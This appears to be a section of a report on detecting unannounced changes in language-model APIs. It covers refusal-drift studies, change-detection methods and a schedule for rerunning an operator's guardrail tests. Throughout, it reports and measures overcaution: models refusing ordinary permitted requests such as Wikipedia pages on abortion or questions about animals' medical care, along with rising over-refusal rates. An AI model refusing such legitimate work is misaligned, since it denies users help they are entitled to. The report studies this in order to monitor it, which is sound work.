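An early study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found the June version less willing to answer sensitive questions. These were openly different versions, but a model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, conducted two months apart under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

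In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues tracked refusals every two weeks in the summer of 2025 by asking models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but refusal rates on some subjects changed sharply without any announcement. In late August, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, or two pages.

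Numbers that small could easily be due to chance, so Dai and colleagues reran some pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused a control page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular checks. They conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. The reruns are good evidence of how the model behaved in September, but without similar reruns from August they are weaker evidence of a change. The task is also unusual, and GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in about 70% of its refusals.

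Pinning a dated version of the model reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two questions about animals' medical care began to draw refusals even though the pinned version was the same. The provider's documentation says that the software around the model, including its safety classifiers, can still change. Over the same period, one component of the measured bias halved while another stayed the same, so an operator who tracks only an overall figure could miss such a change.

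Undated model names offer even less protection. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine providers they examined published a list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. None of the nine let outsiders confirm that they were using the same system as in the published safety tests. Moving a model to another host can also change the guardrail. For example, Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have.

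*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* provides some evidence of more stability, reporting that refusals vary less within a family of models than between families. But the over-refusal rate in one of its stable families rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. That two-point rise is four times the half-point margin in the invented assistant's gate. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors.

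### Detecting an unannounced change

Rerunning a large test set every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes, using the logarithms of the probabilities of the model's top few candidates for the next token, which some APIs return. These vary slightly from run to run, but their averages should stay the same if the system has not changed. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token, and compare the averages over two successive periods. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

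Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Because nobody outside the providers could confirm the changes, the researchers set the alarm to go off only for shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

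The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an operator who rents a main model, a classifier and a judge would expect between two and three suspected changes a year. Rates ranged from zero to 2.2 across providers.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output. It searches for inputs on which the top two tokens are almost tied, so either can appear even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier output-only methods.

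In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, this method found eight changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. The researchers had favoured cheap endpoints, which may change more often.

Neither method shows what changed or whether it matters. Both could also miss a new safety classifier that runs separately from the model, because such a classifier is unlikely to block the letter "x". The operator therefore also needs a fixed set of requests that the guardrail sometimes refuses. With 50 requests that it refuses half the time on average, a rise to 70% in one day's results is about 2.8 standard errors. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) combines a fixed set of prompts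 with a running score like those used in continuous canary tests.

A fault may also affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. A check that sends one request an hour would often have missed them.

### When to rerun the gate

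Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers re-evaluate a system fully when its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, and disclose any change to parts such as classifiers, system prompts or retrieval. An operator can use similar triggers, with a test suited to each:

| What has changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The guardrail's model, policy text or threshold | The whole gate |
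| The main model or its system prompt | The whole gate, with each safeguard also switched off in turn |
| The host or serving software | A replay, then the whole gate if decisions have shifted |
| The documents used for retrieval | A replay of the requests that use them |
| A new method of attack | The adversarial tests |
| The mix of traffic | A recalculation, then a new sample if needed |

After an outside change, the operator can no longer run the old system. The operator should therefore run a replay on the day the guardrail passes and store the decisions. Decisions from a later replay can then be compared with the stored ones, category by category. Some decisions will differ by chance, as in the A/A test.

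A change in the mix of traffic may need only arithmetic. If category $c$ has a share $w_c$ of traffic and the update raised its refusal rate by $\Delta_c$, the overall rise is

$$\Delta = \sum_c w_c \Delta_c.$$

After two weeks, the data on version 2 were still consistent with a rise of up to 0.47 percentage points in the refusal rate for medical questions. Medical questions make up 15% of traffic, so this could mean up to about 140 extra refusals a day. If a health insurer adopts the assistant and medical questions grow to 60% of traffic, with total traffic unchanged, the upper limit becomes about 560 a day. This calculation assumes that the insurer's customers ask medical questions similar to those of existing users, which the operator should check with a new sample.

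The operator also has to rerun tests when nothing seems to have changed. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $\lambda$ the number of harmful unannounced changes per day, and $h$ the damage each one does per day until a check finds it. If the operator checks every $T$ days, a change goes unnoticed for $T/2$ days on average. The total cost per day is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}.$$

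Suppose the main model changes 0.86 times a year, one change in ten is harmful, and a harmful change adds 1,000 over-refusals a day. If the operator counts the burden of a full replay as equal to 100 over-refusals, the best interval between replays is about 29 days. A check with a ten-thousandth of that burden should run about every seven hours, if it can detect the same changes. In practice it will miss some, so the operator needs both the frequent, lighter check and the monthly replay.
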